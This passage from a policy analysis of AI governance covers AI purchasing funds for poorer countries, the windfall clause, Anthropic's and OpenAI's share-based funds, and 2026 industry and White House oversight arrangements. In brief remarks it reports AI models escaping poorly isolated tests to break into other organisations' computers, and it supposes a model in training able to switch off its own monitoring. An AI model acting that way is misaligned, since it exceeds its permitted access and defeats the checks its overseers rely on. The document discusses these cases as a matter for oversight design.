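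A developer can copy a model for free, but each use takes compute, so a compute shortage could create the same kind of queue. A developer with limited capacity would have good commercial reasons to serve a bank in London before a clinic in Malawi that paid a fifth of the price. The fund could reserve capacity years ahead, with contractual penalties if the developer failed to supply it. It could also ask for cheap capacity during the American night, which is the working day in much of Asia.

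Export controls are the greater danger. A clinic that relied on either of the Anthropic models the US government restricted in June 2026 would have lost access immediately. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* advises developing countries to use several providers so that they can switch without rebuilding their systems, according to Financial Express' *AI leadership remains concentrated in THESE countries, says World Bank*. A ministry could also keep the published weights of a smaller model on its own servers, where no foreign government could turn it off.

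### A year of AI for a health ministry

In a hypothetical country with 2,000 rural clinics and 10,000 health workers, the fund buys enough use of a model for each worker to consult it 25 times a day, 250 days a year. That makes 62.5 million consultations a year. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text equal to about three-quarters of an English word. If each consultation takes 4,000 tokens, including the worker's question and the relevant treatment guidelines, the health ministry needs 250 billion tokens a year.

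At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, this would cost $500,000 a year, or less than one cent per consultation. A small model at 20 cents per million tokens would cost $50,000 a year, and an expensive one at $10 would cost $2.5 million. Individual subscriptions at $20 a month would cost $2.4 million a year.

The rest of the programme costs much more. The figures below are invented, but the numbers of clinics without power and internet are based on the World Bank's estimates for rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa. Nearly a third of those schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack reliable internet, according to Cameroon Concord News' *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth*.

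| First-year need | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | 250 billion tokens at $2 per million | $0.5m |
| Electricity | Solar power for 600 clinics at $10,000 | $6.0m |
| Internet | Connections for 1,400 clinics at $1,000 | $1.4m |
| Devices | 10,000 tablets at $150 | $1.5m |
| Training | 10,000 workers at $100 | $1.0m |
| Local-language data | Recording, translation and medical checking | $1.0m |
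| Support and testing | 30 staff at $20,000 | $0.6m |
| **Total** | | **$12.0m** |

The model accounts for about 4 per cent of the total. Even if the developer gave it away, the ministry would still need $11.5 million, and some of what it needs would be hard to get quickly even with the money. Few nurses may both speak a minority language and have time to check thousands of medical answers in it. The 30 support staff could probably earn more at a bank or abroad.

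The quota could also run out early. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and if this raised a consultation to 20,000 tokens, the year's supply would run out by the middle of March. Developers' software often splits text in less common languages into more tokens than the same text in English, so the people the fund was meant to help could use up their allowance fastest. A contract for a set number of consultations of tested quality would protect the ministry better than a contract for tokens.

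A fixed ten-year price like Gavi's would be a mistake for AI. If the market price halved every year, a ministry that paid $500,000 a year for ten years would spend $5 million on something it could have bought for about $1 million. The fund should therefore sign short contracts, or require the supplier to match its lowest price elsewhere.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's definition of a material benefit is a useful standard for judging such a programme. They count only goods or services that a person is actually in a position to experience, not theoretical opportunities. By this standard, a fund that sent 250 billion tokens to clinics without electricity would have given their patients no material benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that markets alone can meet the standard, since the conditions for using AI are so unevenly spread. They also note that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres,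 has called for a global fund for AI.

They also argue that giving people technology can avoid some of the conditions and distortions that come with financial aid, and cite the benefits of mobile phones in poor countries. This would be a good argument for a health assistant that patients could use on phones they already had, but it is weaker for the ministry's programme, which would spend 96 cents of every dollar on ordinary aid projects, such as solar panels and training, that have all the usual difficulties.

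Recipient governments may not be able to fill the gap. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* points out that high public debt leaves many of them with little money for costly AI industrial policies. It describes adoption as more realistic, helped by better governance and conditions that let businesses use AI productively. The World Bank likewise recommends that countries first adopt available tools, then adapt them to local conditions, and only later move towards frontier development.

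Poorer countries could still gain a lot from AI. The Bank expects it to raise productivity meaningfully in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies, not far below the 18.7 per cent in rich ones, according to Cameroon Concord News. But if developing economies mostly lack electricity and internet connections, a large new body to buy AI might be a poor use of the money. An existing development bank could build the connections, and a much smaller office could negotiate with AI developers.

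### What a commitment should pay for

The fund wouldn't need an advance market commitment for ordinary chatbots, because companies have already built them for richer customers. It could negotiate a discount instead. A commitment makes more sense for a product that nobody has a commercial reason to build, such as a spoken medical assistant that works without an internet connection in a language few paying customers speak.

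Suppose this assistant costs $12 million to develop and 5 cents per consultation to run. Once it exists, ministries will bargain the price down towards 5 cents, so the company will never recover its $12 million. If the fund promises an extra $1 for each of the first 20 million consultations, on condition that the company sells at cost afterwards, the company can earn $20 million more. The attempt would then be worthwhile for any company that thought its chance of success was above 60 per cent.

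The pneumococcal vaccine was close to market when the scheme began, so the main problem was factory capacity. An AI medical assistant in a neglected language might be much further away. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) find in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* that the best design differs markedly depending on how far along a product is. For products far from market, Kremer and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that recipient countries pay part of the price, to test whether they want the product. A payment of a few cents would be especially useful for AI, because a system can score well on a medical exam and still be useless to a busy nurse.

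They also warned that companies with nearly finished products have a strong reason to lobby over the specifications. An AI developer might persuade the fund to require the languages its model already handled, then collect the money for work it had done anyway.

### Wide access and dangerous capabilities

Gavi can offer a vaccine to any country poor enough to qualify, because nobody can do much harm with it. The pneumococcal scheme did require countries to show that they could get doses to children, by first reaching 70 per cent coverage with an older vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A similar rule for AI might require clinics to have electricity before they received a model. This would prevent waste but leave out some of the people with the greatest need.

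The Collaborative would have to consider how else a country might use the AI it receives. Ho and colleagues worry that the most powerful systems will be general-purpose and easy to spread. Users could train an imitation on a model's answers, or someone could steal the model's weights from the system that delivers it. AI used for protection might be the most dangerous, since a model that can find and repair security holes in a power grid can also find them for an attacker.

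"International Institutions for Advanced AI" also mentions the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank as a precedent. The bank in Kazakhstan holds low-enriched uranium for countries that lose their normal supply. Power stations can use it, but nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it much further. AI has no equally clear line between safe and harmful uses, because the biological knowledge that helps a model interpret a laboratory test may also help someone working with a dangerous virus.

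Ho and colleagues suggest that members agree on a clear mandate, understand each model's risks and restrict the movement of model weights. The Collaborative might also have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that join a wider safety regime. Either rule would deny patients the benefits of AI because of their government's decisions.

The fund could reduce the conflict by offering every health ministry a small medical model, while giving only members of the safety regime access to frontier systems, through a monitored API. Monitoring might let a foreign company read what patients had told their nurse. To protect patients' privacy, the ministry could remove names before sending the questions, or run the small model on its own servers.

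According to the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. If he is right, the Collaborative could achieve much of its first purpose without distributing anything very dangerous. But countries would then have less reason to accept strict safety rules in return for frontier access, and that exchange was part of the second purpose.

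Models that are cheap to train may not remain harmless either. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years, and withholding it would no longer stop a determined government from obtaining its capabilities. The Collaborative could use those years to repair the systems that such a model might be used to attack, starting with those of the poorer countries it supplies.

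## Paying out the proceeds: the windfall clause and company funds

A fund that buys AI for poorer countries needs money, and donor governments may not provide it. The companies that profit from AI could instead promise part of any enormous future profits or give away some of their shares. The idea of promising profits has mostly not been put into practice, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each set aside a large block of shares.

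### A promise tied to the size of the world economy

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits become larger than any in history. It defines a windfall as a year's profit, before income tax, of at least about 1 per cent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Tying the threshold to world product keeps it meaningful if AI makes the whole economy much larger.

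The rates work like income tax bands. A company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1 per cent of world product, 1 per cent of the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent of the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration.

Suppose world product is $110 trillion and a company earns $2 trillion, or about 1.8 per cent of it. The company owes nothing on the first $110 billion. It owes 1 per cent of the next $990 billion, which is $9.9 billion, and 20 per cent of the remaining $900 billion, which is $180 billion. The total is $189.9 billion.

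| Annual profit | Donation | Share of profit | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| $1tn | $8.9bn | 0.9% | $1 |
| $2tn | $189.9bn | 9.5% | $23 |
| $5tn | $789.9bn | 15.8% | $96 |

A company always keeps more by earning more, because each rate applies only to the profit inside its band. The 1 per cent band raises little money but has a legal purpose, since a company that had already made small payments would find it harder to claim later that it never meant the contract to bind it. In 2020 only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach this band. Alphabet has since reached it too. It earned about $120 billion before tax in 2024 and would have owed roughly $100 million under the clause. No company has come close to the 20 per cent band.

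The donation also depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. Two rivals earning $1 trillion each would together owe $17.8 billion, less than a tenth of what a single company earning $2 trillion would owe. The clause suits cases where one or two companies capture most of the gains. If a dozen companies competed, it might raise almost nothing, even if their products had put just as many people out of work.

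### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues think signing the windfall clause could win a company goodwill from customers and help it recruit researchers who care about its conduct. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages than firms with a poor one, though that gap seems too large for reputation alone to explain. They also think governments would be slower to seize or heavily tax a company that had promised to share its profits. Foreign governments in particular might hesitate, since their own people would expect to benefit.

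The promise was also expected to cost companies little. In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagine a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Allowing for the long wait and the low odds, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

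Their legal argument also relies on this low cost. Directors must act in the company's interest, but American courts usually defer to them on charitable gifts and judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually brought him more than $5 billion. That would have been absurd pay for running a company worth $100 million, but nobody could have known when Facebook granted the options that they would be worth so much.

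This argument has become much weaker for the leading developers. If the same profits were ten years away instead of forty, a 1 per cent chance of earning them would make the promise cost about $20 billion, and a 10 per cent chance about $200 billion. Directors of a company worth over $1 trillion might still have good reasons to sign, especially at a public benefit corporation, but they could hardly call the promise cheap. Start-ups would probably be easier to persuade, and most of them will never earn a windfall.

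A government could tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this may be better overall, and would excuse a company from part of its donation if the donation and its taxes together became too heavy. But a willing company can adopt a clause without the political majority that a tax needs. Taxes also mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. At the American corporate rate of 21 per cent, a $2 trillion profit would bring the US government $420 billion, more than twice the donation, and it would have no duty to send any of that abroad.

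### Whether a court would enforce it

The company would sign its contract with a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. The distributor should be independent of the company, because a chief executive who could decide how to spend the windfall would have another reason to win the race to AGI. *A windfall clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* raises this concern. The 2020 proposal outlines possible distributors, including a trust that the developer would not control.

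A promise to give money away is harder to enforce than an ordinary sale. Contract law in countries such as Britain and the United States generally expects each side to give something, and a charity has little to offer a company. *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* introduces a series of posts that aims to examine, country by country, whether courts would enforce a promise to give money for nothing in return.

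Greenman, commenting on that series, points out that if a company broke its promise, a court might order it to pay damages instead of the promised donation. The court might base those damages on what the promise was worth on the day of signing. In the example above, the company would then pay about $649 million and keep $488 billion a year. Directors could easily approve the promise because its expected cost was low, but that low cost would also make the promise cheap to break. The contract could set the damages in advance, but the distributor would be safer if a court could order the company to pay the promised amount in full.

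### How profits can disappear

A company could also lower its reported profit without breaking its promise. Suppose the company earning $2 trillion starts paying a sister company $900 billion a year for the right to use models it developed itself. It would then report $1.1 trillion in profit and owe $9.9 billion instead of $189.9 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by making the company report consolidated profits, which include those of its affiliates, or by binding the affiliates too.

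Neither rule would catch profit that moves to a separate company with some of the same owners. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that seven technology companies bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside its November offering, and that five of them already sell it chips or computing capacity. Nothing suggests that anyone set the suppliers' prices to hide profits. But an AI developer that overpaid its suppliers would owe less under a windfall clause, and any suppliers that owned shares in it would gain more from the higher prices than they lost as shareholders.

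Reinvestment is the hardest to police because it is often good business. If the company spent $900 billion of its profit on research salaries and rented compute, it would normally deduct all of it in the same year and again owe only $9.9 billion. Buying data centres would reduce the donation more slowly, because accountants spread the cost of a building or a chip over its useful life. Equipment that cost $900 billion and lasted five years would cut the first year's profit by $180 billion and the donation by $36 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to be able to reinvest, since otherwise those that signed would fall behind those that didn't. A distributor would therefore have to show that the spending was unnecessary, and the company's engineers would know far more about that than the distributor.

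Even an honest company can report very different figures for the same period. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), but $72.4 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar items. No cash left the company through those changes. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and cites positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year. A contract would have to specify which of these figures counted, though all of them are far below the $110 billion at which the clause would start to apply. A royalty on sales, like the one planned for seabed minerals, would avoid most of this ambiguity.

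### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approved. Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the board could choose to add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline.

Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations" (Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*). The company ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political gifts in any country. It contrasted the additional 2 per cent with the growing share awards executives receive elsewhere: "We are instead directing that equity to the public benefit" (Qazinform's *Anthropic pledges shares for public good*).

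The stockholders evidently agreed. After the November offering, UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reported that the fund had received nearly 850 million shares. At about $95 each, they were worth roughly $80 billion.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the public owns nothing until the fund gives something away. An American private foundation must distribute at least 5 per cent of its endowment a year, which would be about $4 billion here. A limited liability company has no such minimum and has to disclose less, according to Boston 25 News. It can also pay individuals in ways that a charity cannot, but Anthropic gets no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity. Giving up an early deduction for this freedom could be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to pay people who lose their jobs. Before it announced the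 fund, Anthropic had committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers, equal to a quarter of 1 per cent of the value of the fund's shares.

### Nine per cent or thirteen

In October, Business Today noted that Anthropic had not explained its baseline, how it would count the rises or whether the fund's stake would have a ceiling. UA.News has since reported that the baseline is the offer price of $83 a share and the first step is about $124.50, but the later steps could still be counted in two ways.

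If each step adds half of the original $83, the steps fall at $124.50, $166, $207.50 and $249. If each step is 50 per cent above the last, they fall at $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. When the share price has tripled to $249, the company has therefore reached either four steps or two. The table assumes that the share count stays at about 17 billion and that the fund has not given any shares away.

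| At a share price of $249 | Steps passed | Fund's stake | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step is half of the original price | 4 | 13% | $550bn |
| Each step is 50% above the last | 2 | 9% | $380bn |
| The board adds nothing | Either | 5% | $210bn |

The company's wording fits the first method better because it describes each rise as measured from the baseline. But if the price rose tenfold, the first method would let the fund reach 41 per cent of the company, compared with 15 per cent under the second. Investors would probably have objected to 41 per cent, so Anthropic may well intend the second method or a ceiling. Anthropic should also say whether it means the share price or the value of the whole company, because a company can increase its total value just by selling new shares.

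The board's discretion matters more than the arithmetic. At the first step, 2 per cent of the company would be worth about $42 billion. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly, and this would be costly. A board with $900 billion of commitments might prefer to sell the shares to pay for chips.

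*Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders together choose all the directors, so outside shareholders could do little to stop a generous board. This makes it easier for the board to add the shares, but the people who hope to receive the money have no vote on the decision either.

### Shares compared with a cut of profits

A company can reduce the value of a promise of profits more easily than the value of shares. If Anthropic reinvests its profit wisely, it reports less income this year, but its share price should rise because investors expect more income later. If it moved profit to a company with different owners, its share price would fall and every other shareholder would lose too, so the fund would have powerful allies if it objected.

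A stake also has value long before a windfall. Anthropic's fund held about $80 billion of shares when the company had only just made its first quarterly operating profit and would have owed nothing under a windfall clause.

If a company paid out all its profit before tax, the windfall clause would bring in more than a 5 per cent stake only once profits passed about $1.4 trillion a year. For a 13 per cent stake, the threshold is about $3 trillion. A company could reasonably do both, giving shares now and promising a higher rate on any profits above the threshold.

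Shares are risky because their price can fall. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, the fund's holding was worth about $5 billion less than at $95. Anthropic doesn't expect to pay a dividend in the foreseeable future, so the fund can benefit people only by selling its shares or giving them away. Selling quickly would push the price down, but selling slowly would leave future recipients dependent on one AI company's success. If AI disappointed, they would get little but would also need less help. They would do worst if AI put many people out of work and one of Anthropic's competitors made most of the money.

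### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI gave shares to a nonprofit instead of a subsidiary. When it restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation kept control of the company and received about 26 per cent of it, then worth around $130 billion. The Foundation also got a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Anthropic's board could add shares much sooner, but the Foundation's right does not depend on a later decision by the company.

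The Foundation said it would spend $25 billion on two programmes, one on health and curing diseases and the other on AI resilience, meaning defences against the risks AI creates. In 2026 it committed $1 billion as it built up its grant-making. The $1 billion is less than 1 per cent of its stake's 2025 value, but five times what Anthropic has committed to its work on jobs.

The law requires a nonprofit to use its assets for its charitable purposes, and state attorneys general can take it to court if it doesn't. This makes OpenAI's arrangement more secure than a subsidiary whose owner may be able to change its plans. But the law leaves the Foundation's directors a very wide choice of recipients, and most of those directors also sat on the company's board after the restructuring. Curing a disease could help people everywhere, but it would not replace the wages of someone who had lost a job to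 AI.

### Public wealth funds and the Sanders bill

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies. It would pay its returns directly to people, including those with no investments. Sam Altman has also talked to lawmakers from both parties about giving the public equity in AI companies. Alaska has run something similar since 1982, investing oil money and paying residents a yearly dividend. A fund that owned many companies would not depend on guessing which AI developer would succeed.

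Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further with a bill to give the public a 50 per cent stake in AI companies. If a company created that stake by issuing new shares, every existing owner's fraction would halve, so Anthropic's fund would drop from 5 per cent of the company to 2.5. The companies would probably argue in court that the government was taking their owners' property without the compensation the Constitution requires. Bostrom's proposal of open global investment relies on governments promising not to take property this way.

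Foreigners could lose from such a law. A pension fund in Canada or Japan that had bought Anthropic shares would lose half its stake in the company, and the gain would go to the American public. This objection is weaker for OpenAI's idea, because a fund that bought shares at the market price would take nothing from existing owners.

*Democratising AI* (2023) treats profit sharing partly as compensation for the human work and creativity in the data that trains AI. People in many countries wrote the books, articles and computer code in that data, so a dividend paid only to Americans would leave most of them uncompensated.

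| Arrangement | Does the promise bind? | Who chooses the recipients? | Can people outside the US benefit? | Money before or after disruption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Yes, once a company signs, if courts enforce it | An independent distributor | Yes, by design | Probably after, because profits must come first |
| Anthropic's fund | The 5% has moved, but the extra 2% is optional | Anthropic | Possibly, with no guaranteed share | Could be before |
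| OpenAI Foundation | Yes, for charitable purposes in general | The Foundation's board | Yes, especially through medical research | Before, in small amounts so far |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | No, it is a proposal | Presumably Congress | Probably not | Before, if it starts early |
| Sanders bill | Only if it becomes law | Presumably Congress | Probably not | Before, if it passes soon |

The windfall clause's greatest weakness is timing. A company might replace many workers years before its profits reached 1 per cent of world product, and if competition kept prices low, its profits might never get there. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the payments as a kind of insurance for people who become unemployable, but those people would be paid only if the company that replaced them had also become the richest in history.

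### What the critics want

Most criticism of Anthropic's fund is about control. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control". Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said the announcement reflected more an intention than an act. Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy welcomed it but wanted to see evidence, and advised the fund to support existing, effective nonprofits.

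Anthropic responds that the fund needs flexibility because AI is moving quickly and may require "bolder approaches". It has promised more details about the fund's governance in the coming months, and a public-benefit report. The need for flexibility is a fair reason to leave the choice of programmes open, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic needs to own the fund, since an independent trust could have been just as flexible.

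The company also points out that it has pledged more than the fund. With the founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their equity and a programme that matches employees' donations, about 20 per cent of its shares should go to public purposes. According to UA.News, employees may have pledged about $23 billion, and the company's matching gifts could add $53 billion. But the employees choose the charities, and much of the money will probably go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. These may be excellent causes, but a displaced call-centre worker in Manila would have no say in the choice and might receive none of the money.

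Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. That would end Anthropic's control over the shares at once. Each person would get two and a half shares, worth about $240, if the shares were split among all Americans, or a tenth of a share, worth less than $10, if they were split among everyone in the world. The fund could instead sell 4 per cent of its holding each year and give $320 to each of 10 million people, which would matter a great deal to a family in a poor country. At present, Anthropic would choose the recipients.

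## The oversight bodies forming in 2026

American AI companies choose most of their own safety rules. Pressure to change this grew in the summer of 2026, after AI models got out of poorly isolated tests and broke into other organisations' computers. By December, three American arrangements were forming: a standards body that the largest labs plan to run, a set of promises that companies signed at the White House, and a federal task force. None of them gives a foreign government any power over the companies. The EU already has some power over models on its market, and many scientists and political leaders want an international body that could do more.

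### How the labs' plan lost its government

The standards body began as Hassabis's July proposal for an industry-funded, government-backed tester. Independent technical experts would have a majority on its board, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model from any country would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Start-ups and universities would be exempt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the legal power to block unsafe models.

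White House officials showed a version of the plan to President Trump and several companies in mid-August. Trump then telephoned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. One official said Zuckerberg opposed the plan. However, The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that he didn't ask Trump to drop it, only to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch approach. Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also spoke to Trump. Trump took no further steps towards a regulator, according to TVN24's *Bez zmian. Ta trójka miała przekonać Trumpa*. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find agreement within the industry before the government got involved.

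In a June executive order, the US government asked for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). By September, officials were considering two possible regulators, both of which industry would run, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*.

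Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead without the government. They hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Stan relies on a report in The Information that cited unnamed sources, so the details may change.

The Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, decide what qualifications auditors need, and define what the labs' voluntary promises mean in practice. Those definitions could be quite useful, because if two labs promise to delay a model until it has "adequate safeguards", nobody can compare the promises unless both labs define "adequate" the same way.

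The industry already has a safety group, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members share research and information about threats, but it cannot make them submit a model for testing. The labs want the Authority to be more forceful, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. One sceptic who had worked with the Forum said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

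### What makes FINRA binding

The labs' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. It oversees more than 3,000 firms, which help fund it and have representatives on its board, according to Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*.

FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join it, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to give up that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules, can change them, and can overturn FINRA's penalties. A firm that loses its appeal to the SEC can go to court.

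Membership of the Standards Authority would be voluntary, and no public regulator would oversee it. A lab that disliked a test result could leave and release its model anyway, and no official could correct a rule that unfairly favoured the founders. The labs have not said what enforcement powers the Authority would have, but without a change in the law, it could do little more than criticise or expel a member.

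The lack of a public regulator also creates an antitrust risk. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their private wires to two Texas brokers without telling the brokers why. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied, partly because the SEC had no power to review what the exchange had done. In 1975 the Court protected FINRA's predecessor from an antitrust suit because the SEC closely supervised the rules in dispute. If the Authority persuaded cloud companies to refuse a developer that had failed its tests, it would be in much the same position as the exchange in *Silver*.

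Compulsory membership and a public regulator do not guarantee good inspections. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without discovering his fraud, and the SEC missed it too. FINRA also rarely approves new investment products, whereas an AI standards body would spend much of its time judging products before release. Amodei's comparison with aviation fits that job better, because the aviation regulator must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can use it.

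### Who should test the models

Members of the labs' working group disagree about whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some, but several members think it lacks the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. With the labs' money, the Authority could buy more compute and pay better salaries.

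But its testers would then depend on the companies they were testing. If they discovered three days before a launch that a founding company's model could break into a power company's network, they would have to recommend a delay to a company that pays perhaps a third of their budget. Using outside testers would not solve this if each lab chose its own, because a lab might not rehire a tester who caused too much trouble.

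There is good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the firms that audit factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its auditor. For the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories responded by polluting less. The Authority could copy most of this without running any tests itself, although far fewer people can test a frontier model than can measure factory pollution.

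The names under discussion suggest that few qualified people are independent of the AI companies. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, is well qualified and already advises the Commerce Department's testing centre. But he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the controlling shareholder of OpenAI, and he would be helping to set standards for that company.

### Whether the rules would protect the largest labs

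Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang feared that a regulator would cement the lead of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting those labs write them.

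Safety rules can protect large companies from competition in two ways. First, the cost of complying can take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If the tests for a new model cost $20 million, a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04 per cent of its revenue on them, while a competitor with $100 million would spend a fifth. Hassabis's exemption for start-ups would deal with much of this problem. Second, a rule can favour the way the largest labs already work. For example, requiring developers to be able to withdraw a faulty model would exclude anyone who publishes model weights, since nobody can recall them.

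Meta and Nvidia have interests of their own. Meta can easily afford tests, and Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if development slowed. Gomez's complaint is harder to dismiss because his company is much smaller than the rivals that would write the rules.

The Authority would decide which models count as frontier models and therefore need testing. The first round would probably not cover Meta and most developers of open models, but three of their competitors could later change the definition to include them. A board with an independent majority, as in Hassabis's original plan, would be a good safeguard. The labs could also let outsiders appeal the definition.

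Leaving Meta out would weaken the Authority too. If the three founders each waited 30 days for test results while Meta released a comparable model immediately, they would soon be under pressure to shorten the wait. Zuckerberg instead wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). This might be enough for faults that mainly annoy customers, but it is much less convincing for accidents that could cost other people more than the company is worth.

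### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. He called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks. A company monitors its models during training and use, looking for dangerous abilities and attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

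If the auditor finds that a model in training can switch off its own monitoring, it tells the committee, which should order a repair. If the committee lets the run continue, nobody outside the company can use the accord to stop it. The committee may not be very independent either. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and could replace directors who obstructed him.

On 3 December, US administration officials met the companies and announced dates for some of these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

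| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold the first compliance review by the board committee |

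The dates make the promises easier to check, but the auditors could start work a month before the companies have minimum standards to audit against. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord doesn't specify a common testing method, so two companies could both pass with very different levels of safety. The signatories promised to meet regularly and develop shared standards, which might eventually solve this.

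Those meetings could be the most important part of the accord, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. It seems too hopeful to expect the accord to work like the narrow antitrust waiver that Amodei had said the labs would need to discuss slowing down together. The president's signature may discourage the Justice Department from suing, but it cannot repeal the Sherman Act or stop private lawsuits. Somebody has already sued four of the labs for allegedly agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

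The accord may still have some legal effect. American law forbids companies from misleading customers and investors, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor could be sued. The text also leaves open whether the four steps might become law. The accord adds little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but it adds more for companies that had promised less.

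### The Super Intelligence Force

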